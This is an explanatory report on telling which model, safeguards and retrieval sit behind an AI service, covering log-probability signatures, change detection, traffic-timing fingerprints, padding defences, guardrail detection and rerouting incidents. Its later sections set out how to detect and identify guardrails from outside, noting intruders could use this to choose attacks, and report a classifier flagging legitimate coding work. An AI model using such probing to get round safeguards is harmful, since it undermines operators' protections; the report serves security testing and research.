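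In a test with open models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's. This was true even when the other model was the last training snapshot before the finished Olmo 2.

Working out an unknown ellipse takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, where d is the model's hidden size. That is five outputs for a hidden size of two and about 8.4 million for 4,096. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, collecting them would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling the hidden size multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because a faster method may exist.

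Under one proposal, providers would give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced something harmful and the provider denied it, the third party could check the log-probabilities without seeing the prompt or most of the weights. An outsider cannot do this for a closed model without the provider's help. The check covers each token separately, so showing that a whole answer is authentic takes more evidence.

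In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) identify a model using only the order of its tokens from most to least likely. In their example of a random last layer with seven tokens and a hidden size of three, only 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. At realistic sizes, the share is so small that a long ranking almost certainly fits only one model. They prove that finding a last layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though typical cases could be easier.

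The ranking signature is sensitive to even very small changes in a model's weights. After one training step that moved no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of 100 full rankings from the original model fitted the updated one. Lowering the precision of the weights also changed the signature completely, so an honest provider serving a quantised version would fail this check. The check also requires far longer lists of top tokens than services return. Distinguishing one ranking of the open model Olmo 3 8B from those of its Instruct version required the top 2,481 tokens.

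### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Short lists are enough for the simpler task of noticing that an endpoint has changed. Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, repeatedly sends the same very short prompt and requests one token of output with its log-probabilities. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed. Those of GPT-4.1, for example, fluctuated around a steady average over two weeks. The method therefore compares averages from two batches of replies:

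S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − ā′ᵢ|

Here n is the number of distinct tokens across the two batches, and āᵢ and ā′ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in each batch. Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and are −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15 now. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so S is 0.10. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that reply. A permutation test, like the one for the MMD test, then shows whether S is larger than noise would explain.

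To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with the MMD test and with a set of 100 algebra questions:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

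The AUC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the cost advantage is much clearer than the accuracy advantage. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The MMD test could reliably detect deletion only when half the weights were removed. All three methods struggled with LoRA, which changes the weights far less per step.

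The researchers also sampled 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19.

These counts probably leave out many small changes. Because the researchers had no record of what providers had changed, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, much more than in the example. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

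### Which providers still return log-probabilities

In the 2025 survey, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. These included endpoints for all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's, and many open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The xAI results contradict the 2025 paper on ellipse signatures, which calls OpenAI the only major commercial provider that allows access to log-probabilities.

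OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave out the log-probability settings unless they turn off reasoning, the extra text that a model writes for itself before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. The restriction is older than these models. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview.

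Support for log-probabilities can be unreliable even with reasoning off. In March 2026, developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more candidates. One developer later found that GPT-5.4 worked again.

The evidence for Google is thinner. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply did not cover Google's own interface.

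### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small model changes without log-probabilities. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that the answer starts with the same token almost every time.

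If the scores of tokens A and B differ by δ and no other token matters, the probability of A at temperature T is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

The table shows what happens to this probability when an update changes δ by 0.01, with and without a tie beforehand:

| Temperature | Tie: δ goes from 0 to 0.01 | No tie: δ goes from 2 to 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 88.1% to 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | Stays at almost 100% |
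| 0.001 | 50% to almost 100% | Stays at almost 100% |

Chauvin and colleagues describe this as a phase transition. They measure how detectable a small change is by a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. For two tokens, their general formula reduces to:

SNR² = p(1 − p) g² / T²

Here p is the probability of A, and g is how fast δ changes with the weights. With a tie, p is one half, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, either p or 1 − p shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero.

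Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties in practice, although in theory these should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and small variations in the computation. Their method, B3IT, searches for border inputs by sending short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers vary. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

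B3IT measures the total variation distance between the old and new answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their frequencies. If A and B each made up half the reference answers and all three new answers are A, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of an unchanged model doing so on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

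B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method, the MMD test at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT performed nearly as well as log-probability tracking. It detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78 percent. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the figure may not apply to the most capable models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model wrote.

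In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog, saying it would now send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. None of the 37 changes in the earlier study had confirmation this strong, though the announcement covers only one of the eight.

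### What a detected change does not show

Neither method can distinguish a new model from a change in how the old one is run. The tests allow for small random variation between requests, which the 2025 paper attributes partly to requests running on different processors. But if a provider permanently moves the same weights to new processors or updates its software, the averages can shift and trigger an alarm. Border inputs may be especially sensitive to these changes, since many of the ties exist only because of rounding.

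Quantisation and new system prompts can also trigger an alarm. A customer may well want to know about either change, but neither means the provider has substituted another model.

Even a change in the tokeniser, which converts between text and tokens, can look like a new model to a tester who checks only the text. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed completely while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change in the tokeniser.

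The 2026 paper argues that providers should disclose any lasting change in outputs, whatever its cause, because it can affect applications and make research hard to reproduce. Infrastructure faults can matter to users too. The paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and degraded 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. For someone investigating substitution, though, an alarm is only a reason to run a more expensive test against reference samples.

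A model's behavior can also change without triggering an alarm. Both methods assume that the provider treats monitoring requests like any others, and they normally examine only the start of the answer. For instance, a provider could make its model stop writing sooner at busy times without changing the first token.

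## Identifying a model from timing and encrypted traffic

All the methods described so far require reading the endpoint's replies. Someone who sees only encrypted traffic can still record the arrival time and size of each packet in a reply, as in passive network fingerprinting. Both depend partly on which model generated the reply.

### How an encrypted reply leaks information

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. TLS hides the contents of each piece but adds a fixed number of bytes, C, so the length remains visible:

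encrypted size = original size + C

In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a 95-byte packet carried the token "Port" and a 93-byte packet carried "ug". Each packet had 91 bytes of overhead, so an observer could tell from the sizes that the tokens had four and two characters. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens and how they phrase their answers, so the sequence of packet sizes varies between models.

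The gaps between packets depend on how long each token takes to compute. A larger model needs more computation per token, and faster hardware shortens the gaps. Serving software also affects them. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The server can send the accepted tokens together, so predictable text arrives in clusters and faster than difficult text.

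In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these variations to learn about users' conversations. On open systems, they could tell medical questions from coding questions with more than 90 percent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. Later researchers used similar measurements to identify the model.

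The network adds its own delays. If the server sends packet i at time tᵢ, it arrives at time aᵢ:

aᵢ = tᵢ + l + εᵢ

Here l is the steady delay of the route and εᵢ is jitter, the part that varies from packet to packet. The gap between two arrivals is then:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The steady delay cancels out, so distance alone does not make a server harder to fingerprint. The jitter remains, and it can be much larger than the timing differences between models.

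### The user and the network observer

A user can time replies without special equipment, usually by measuring the time to first token (the wait before any text appears) and the tokens per second after that. The user also knows the question and the answer, and can send the same question to a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers. For each of two sets of test questions, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each reseller's response times by that of the official service. The ratio was above 2 in more than a third of the 48 cases. Switching between models could cause such irregular timing, but so could overloaded servers or an extra guardrail.

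A network observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, sees only other people's packets. The destination address often reveals which company is answering, as Carlini and Nasr point out, so the observer mainly needs the traffic pattern to tell that company's models apart. If the user goes through a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an intermediate server, the address may not even reveal the company.

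The observer also needs a good place to record the traffic. *MINT* (2026), a study of how generative AI loads networks, notes that Wi-Fi and 5G add delays that mask an application's own timing, and that background traffic easily contaminates recordings. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, adds that a company analyzing traffic has to train a classifier for each provider, gets only a probabilistic answer, and cannot tell which program or employee produced the traffic.

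### "LLMs Have Rhythm"

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, designed their method for a user who suspects that a supposedly original model is really another company's, resold at a higher price. They first ran 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on one graphics processor and measured the time between tokens. They then measured the gaps between packets on a local network, and over the internet between a server in Qatar and a client in Sweden. The table gives the average gap for five of the models in milliseconds, with the standard deviation in brackets:

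| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Gemma 2B | 3.1 (0.5) | 3.5 (6.8) | 60 (105) |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 (0.6) | 6.4 (5.0) | 125 (187) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 (0.6) | 7.3 (6.0) | 124 (184) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

On the same machine, a few dozen gaps would be enough to tell Llama 2 7B from Llama 3 8B. Over the internet, the two models' average gaps differ by about 1 millisecond while individual gaps vary by more than 180 milliseconds, so the average is no use for telling them apart. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute the longer gaps over the internet to network conditions, but a steady delay cannot lengthen the average gap, so much of the increase probably comes from many tokens travelling in one packet.

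On the local network, the models' timing was still recognisably different, and the researchers did not train a classifier. For internet traffic, they trained a neural network. It memorised the raw packet sizes and gaps and failed to generalise to new data, so they calculated 36 summary features over half-second windows, including the packet rate, the spread and regularity of the gaps, and the correlation between gap and size. With these features, the classifier identified most of the 16 models with an F1 score above 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's identifications of a model that are right) and recall (the share of that model's traffic that it finds). Scores for the closely related Phi models were between 0.6 and 0.7.

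The team then recorded traffic from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, covering ten models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained the network on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it under three conditions:

| Test traffic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Recorded on a different day | 85% |
| Recorded in Sweden, after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Sent through a VPN server in Germany | 71% |

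Most errors were mix-ups between models from the same company. A network observer often knows the company already and needs to tell its models apart. The error pattern also leaves it unclear how much of the score comes from the models, since each company's website formats and sends text in its own way. All the recordings used wired connections, so the scores may be lower on Wi-Fi.

### The benchmark of September 2026

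In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected far more data under more controlled conditions. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, recording 60,000 conversations. The prompts covered six kinds of request, including summaries, code and mathematics. The researchers ran open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server with two Nvidia H100 processors. They tested no commercial service, although the paper's full title refers to "Cloud LLM Services".

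Their classifier used 168 features of packet size, timing, direction and order to choose from a fixed list of models. It identified the right one 97.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 98.5 percent with five models on the list and 92.2 percent with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 features, accuracy fell from 76 percent with five models to 48.8 percent with twenty.

The researchers repeated the test on a smaller sample to find out which features mattered. The full set scored 95.7 percent. Features of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, scored 94.2 percent alone, packet sizes 87.8 percent, and timing 66.5 percent. Removing either packet sizes or timing from the full set made no difference, because the burst features contain much of the same information. Removing the burst features lowered accuracy to 86.3 percent.

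The researchers also measured the information in bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They estimated that the number of bytes in the reply's bursts provided 3.02 bits and the gaps between packets provided 1.68.

Some of this information seems to have little to do with how the models write. Each model's smallest burst was nearly the same size in every reply, but there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that streaming, termination or metadata records in the serving software may explain this. For example, if each message included the model's name, a longer name would make every message longer. A commercial service that formats its messages differently might not leak the same information.

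The fingerprints also depended on the prompts and settings. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 93.2 percent on unchanged prompts. It fell to 69.5 percent when the researchers added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task, and to between 75 and 88.8 percent when they changed the temperature. Guessing would have scored 10 percent, so the traffic still contained a lot of information about the model. But an application's system prompt could reduce accuracy similarly if the classifier had been trained on traffic without it.

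### The model or the installation

Timing depends on the hardware as well as the model. When Alhazbi and colleagues moved their open models from the GPU to the CPU of the same computer, the average time between tokens rose from 3–10 milliseconds to 20–140 milliseconds. They argue that a tester can calibrate the fingerprint to the hardware, which usually stays the same in a commercial service, and recalibrate it after a change. But an outsider may not know when the hardware has changed.

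If a provider moved Llama 3 8B to a processor twice as fast as the one in the first experiment, the average time between tokens would fall from 7.0 to 3.5 milliseconds. On the old processor, Gemma 2B took 3.1 milliseconds and Phi 2.7B took 3.8, so a classifier that relied on speed would probably mistake Llama 3 8B for one of these much smaller models. The user would then wrongly suspect that the provider had substituted a cheaper model.

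Pouryousef and colleagues also interpret their result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. Two models derived from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were easy to tell apart, while a Phi model and a Llama model were confused most often, so the fingerprint does not depend only on a model's architecture. They did not run the same model on different hardware, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a fingerprint still identifies a model after its hardware changes.

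Such differences between installations are common. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 endpoints for a single open model, gpt-oss-120B, six of which serve it at reduced precision. *NetEcho* (2025) cites research in which packet sizes and timing revealed whether a service used techniques such as speculative decoding. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how tiny numerical differences in the computation can reveal the serving software and the type of processor from the text of replies alone.

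A change in timing is therefore weak evidence of model substitution. Like a shift in log-probabilities, it is only a reason to compare the replies with reference samples. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured the performance of open models at different hosts, recommends this kind of comparison before claiming that two providers serve the same weights. Matching speeds don't prove that the models are the same, since different models can run equally fast.

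### Padding, batching and delays

Providers can make streamed traffic less informative by adding meaningless bytes to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching), inserting fake packets or changing the timing.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, measured the first three, but for a different task. Their classifier tried to pick out conversations about whether money laundering is legal from thousands on other subjects. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked relatively poorly:

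| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in each message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked better for most of the other models tested, and batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. Batching also delays the output. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a batch of five reaches the user every 100 milliseconds, and a batch of 50 once a second.

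Padding every packet to the same size hides more than random padding. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that constant-size padding cut the accuracy of an attack that recognised users' questions to 2 percent, the same as guessing. But every packet must then be as large as the largest possible one. If a packet can carry up to five tokens of up to 20 bytes each, the provider has to send 100 bytes of text and padding even for a single four-letter word.

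Padding hides the sizes of packets but not the gaps between them. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, timing alone was enough to identify the right model about two thirds of the time, so a provider that used only padding would probably still leave a usable fingerprint. Sending packets at a constant rate would hide the gaps, but it uses more bandwidth and slows the reply. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets because they do not delay the real tokens.

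Cloudflare added random padding to its AI services in March 2024, after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that token lengths could reveal parts of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own findings in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while other providers had declined or not replied.

Sources disagree about how far OpenAI's padding extends. *NetEcho*, published in October 2025, says OpenAI pads only its web chatbot's traffic. But according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, its developer interface also adds random characters to streamed messages by default, and developers can turn this off to save bandwidth. "LLMs Have Rhythm" recorded its ten commercial models before the 2025 fixes, so its method might score lower on the same services now.

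None of these measurements shows how well the defences hide a model's identity. Batching could even help an observer recognise the provider, because providers do it differently. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that most of the services they tested sent about one token per message, while Claude 3 Haiku sent six and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. They think these two providers probably chose batching to reduce the number of messages or screen updates rather than to protect privacy.

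## Telling which safeguards are in place

When an AI application refuses a request, the refusal can come from the model's safety training, an input guardrail, an output guardrail or another model to which a router passed the request. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and it replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." Any of the four could have produced this reply:

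| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| Model's training | The model read the question and wrote the apology |
| Input guardrail | A classifier flagged the question, and the software sent a stored apology without consulting the model |
| Output guardrail | The model wrote an answer, a classifier flagged it, and the software sent a stored apology instead |
| Router | The router passed the question to a more cautious model, which wrote the apology |

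A shop's customer sees the same refusal message, whatever produced it, but the shop needs to know the source to fix the problem. A clearer system prompt might help if the model refused, but it probably won't if an input guardrail blocked the question, because the model never received it.

The waiting time gives a clue. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the total time for a request that passes through two external filters as a sum:

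total time = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network delay

Suppose each guardrail takes 25 milliseconds to reach and 50 to run. The model takes half a second to write a short refusal and eight seconds to write a full answer. A block by the input guardrail then arrives after 75 milliseconds, a refusal by the model after 650 milliseconds, and a block by the output guardrail after about eight seconds.

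Some guardrails cause large differences in response time. In the security tool in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), requests that the input guardrail blocked took about half a second, while those that passed took 10 to 15 seconds. Each check was a complete call to a language model, so a request that passed needed three calls in a row. Other guardrails are much faster. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for different guard models, and the fastest checks would be hard to notice over the internet.

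### How many refusals come from the guardrail

The operator of a system can count exactly how many refusals come from a guardrail and how many from the model, because a guardrail that blocks a request usually sends a fixed text in place of the model's answer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this for WildGuard, an open guardrail, placed in front of two open models. In four tests with 100 harmful requests each, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced only 41 to 45 percent of the refusals.

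The total number of refusals can be a very poor guide to what a guardrail does. In another test, Zhang and colleagues put each of two guardrails in front of the same model. The system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests with the first guardrail and 91 of 100 with the second. The first guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the second produced none of the 91. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system whose guardrail contributes nothing may still be safe, because the model itself refuses harmful requests.

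An outsider doesn't know the guardrail's fixed text, so they have to infer which refusals came from it. This is harder when the guardrail blocks requests that the model would also refuse, which seems to be common, judging by the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026).

### Detecting that a guardrail is present

Hackett and Garraghan's "Behind the Refusal", published in July 2026, describes a way to detect a guardrail from outside and to tell its blocks from the model's refusals. They developed the method at Lancaster University and Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems. The method compares an application's replies to harmless requests with its replies to requests meant to trigger a guardrail but not the model's own refusal. Network testers detect web application firewalls in a similar way.

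The method uses three kinds of signal:

- **Web response:** the status code, the header fields and the structure of the reply. A guardrail may return an error code or add a field about content filtering.
- **Wording:** explicit mentions of blocking, or the same text repeated word for word.
- **Timing:** the total response time and the estimated time per token.

A statistical test then shows whether a difference is too large to be chance. The researchers used Fisher's exact test for signals that are either present or absent. Suppose a certain apology appears in none of ten replies to harmless requests and in eight of ten replies to suspicious ones. If both kinds of request were equally likely to produce it, all eight apologies would fall in the suspicious group only about once in 2,800 times. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements such as response time,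 because it compares the whole distributions of two sets of values.

Hackett and Garraghan tested every combination of nine guardrails, three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and six patterns for reporting a block, for a total of 162 configurations. Each run used 40 requests: ten harmless ones and ten each for toxic content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model will read).

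The method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms when there was none. Two simpler methods did worse:

| Method | Guardrails detected correctly | False alarms without a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of signal | 100% | None |
| Web response only | 67% | Not stated |
| Language model judging the text of the replies | 86% | 33% |

The web response alone was not enough because some of the six patterns leave it unchanged. For example, a guardrail can return an ordinary apology with status code 200, which means success.

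Timing was the least reliable of the three signals. An unprotected model sometimes writes a shorter reply to a suspicious request, and that reply arrives sooner, so a tester who relied on timing could mistake the model's own refusal for a guardrail's block.

The evidence on false alarms is probably weaker than the evidence on detection. The language model's 33 percent false-alarm rate would fit one error in three controls, one for each model tested without a guardrail. If there were only three controls, a method that raises false alarms 30 percent of the time would still have had about a one-in-three chance of raising none.

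### Telling a guardrail's block from a model's refusal

Once the method detects a guardrail, it records the pattern of signals that accompanies a block and uses that pattern to classify later refusals. On 100 new requests, it distinguished guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98 percent.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, equals 2PR / (P + R). If the method found 96 percent of the blocks and every label was right, F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.96 / 1.96, or 98 percent. F1 would also be 98 percent if precision and recall were both 98 percent, so the score alone does not show which kind of error the method makes.

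F1 also depends on how common guardrail blocks are. Suppose a method recognises 98 percent of blocks and wrongly labels 2 percent of the model's own refusals as blocks. With 50 blocks and 50 model refusals, F1 is 98 percent. With 10 blocks and 90 model refusals, the method finds 9.8 blocks on average but also mislabels 1.8 refusals, so F1 falls to 91 percent. When most of an application's refusals come from the model, a larger share of the apparent blocks are likely to be model refusals.

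The method separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly for five of the nine guardrails. If the 98 percent is a plain average over all nine, the other four averaged about 95 or 96 percent.

The researchers also compared each vendor's description of its guardrail with the categories the guardrail seemed to react to, and the two broadly agreed. One classifier that its vendor describes as detecting prompt injection also reacted weakly to jailbreaks. The two categories overlap, so the vendor's description and the test result may both be right.

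The researchers built all the configurations themselves. The published results do not show how accurate the method is on commercial applications, which may combine several guardrails, a long system prompt and a router. The method was designed for security testers, who can use it to check whether the guardrail they paid for is working. Intruders could use the same information to choose an attack.

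### Identifying a particular guardrail

The method in "Behind the Refusal" detects a guardrail without identifying which one it is. "Peering Behind the Shield" (Yang et al., Findings of the ACL, July 2026) describes a way to test whether an application uses a particular guardrail, or a version derived from it, by sending inputs to which that guardrail reacts distinctively.

Yang and colleagues tested four candidates, which were WildGuard and the first three versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's open guardrail. They built 11 applications on Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o. In each group, one had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different one. For every application, the method correctly determined whether each candidate was present, both when the guardrail checked inputs and when it checked outputs.

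Accuracy can look high here even for a useless method, because only one of the 11 applications in each group contained the candidate, WildGuard. Always answering "no" would have been right 91 percent of the time. But the AUC was also 1.00, so every application with the candidate scored higher than every application without it.

The method can identify a guardrail's family without identifying the exact product. It gives each application a score from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as a match. In the test for the original LlamaGuard as an input guardrail, the guardrails AegisDefensive and AegisPermissive scored 1.00 and 0.81. Both are fine-tuned versions of LlamaGuard, so Yang and colleagues count these matches as correct. A customer would need more evidence to tell which of the three is running.

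Output guardrails were harder to identify than input guardrails because they read only what the model writes, which an outsider can't control directly. In the test for LlamaGuard 2, an application that used LlamaGuard 3 scored 0.22 when the guardrail checked inputs and 0.44, only slightly below 0.5, when it checked outputs.

Yang and colleagues also tested 36 applications, covering every combination of one of five guardrails, or none, at the input stage and one of the five, or none, at the output stage. The method was again right every time, so a second guardrail did not hide the first in these tests.

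The main limitation is that the tester has to suspect the right guardrail in advance. Yang and colleagues tested four candidates, all open guardrails built on language models. They did not test rule-based filters or general models given a system prompt to act as guardrails, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a harder problem. They argue that many developers will adapt an open guardrail rather than build one, citing more than 335,000 downloads of LlamaGuard 3 in March 2025. That argument does not apply to services like ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers run their own classifiers. Such a service could still have a guardrail even if the test ruled out all four candidates.

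The paper also describes a use for guardrail owners, who could check whether someone is using their guardrail without permission.

### Detecting document retrieval

Document retrieval can cause refusals that look like the effect of a safeguard. If a shop tells its chatbot to answer only from the returns policy, the chatbot may decline any question that the policy does not cover. An outsider could easily mistake this for a guardrail that blocks certain subjects.

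*Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-ID, a set of six methods for detecting retrieval-augmented generation, suited to three levels of prior knowledge about the service. Accuracy reached nearly 100 percent when the tester knew both the model and the document database, and up to 99.97 percent when the tester knew only part of this or none of it. These are the highest figures, so a particular method may do worse on a particular service. After detecting retrieval, RAG-ID can also infer which model and database the service uses.

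*The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) tries to identify the retriever, the component that selects the documents. It includes a test on OpenWebUI, a real application for chatting with uploaded documents. Such applications add steps that simpler experiments leave out. They divide documents into overlapping pieces, may rewrite the user's question before searching, and may use a second model to reorder the results. Each step affects which text reaches the main model, so it can obscure the retriever's own behaviour.

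### Safety routing that users noticed

When a router passes a sensitive request to another model, that model may give an ordinary answer instead of a refusal, leaving little evidence for the methods that detect guardrails. In the best-known cases, people noticed the routing from a change in tone, a model name in technical data or a company document.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

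Users discovered the routing in late September. According to lex-au's independent *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, someone posted technical data from ChatGPT on September 27 that showed messages going to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI had not documented a model by that name. Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed the routing the next day and said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered it, which is a broader category than acute distress.

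Subscribers objected mainly to the lack of control. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off and that it was not clear when ChatGPT switched models. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive questions to a reasoning model, partly because it considered the newer GPT-5.2 Instant better at handling them. An outsider who identified the router in October would therefore have had outdated information by the end of the year.

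A similar case followed in February 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user described how Codex suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex but now suspected a different model, and turned on detailed logs, which confirmed the suspicion by showing the model name GPT-5.2.

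The cause was a cybersecurity safeguard. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. In a reply quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company told users they could verify themselves to regain access and said it planned to add notices. The Hacker News user later wrote that the rerouting had returned despite verification.

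Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. Vaughan also found dozens of reports from developers who said the classifier had flagged legitimate work.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's June 2026 safeguard against helping with advanced AI development was harder to notice than either router, because Fable 5 kept answering. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording of the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. According to the card, Anthropic would keep using Fable 5 instead of switching to another model, but would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or using a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

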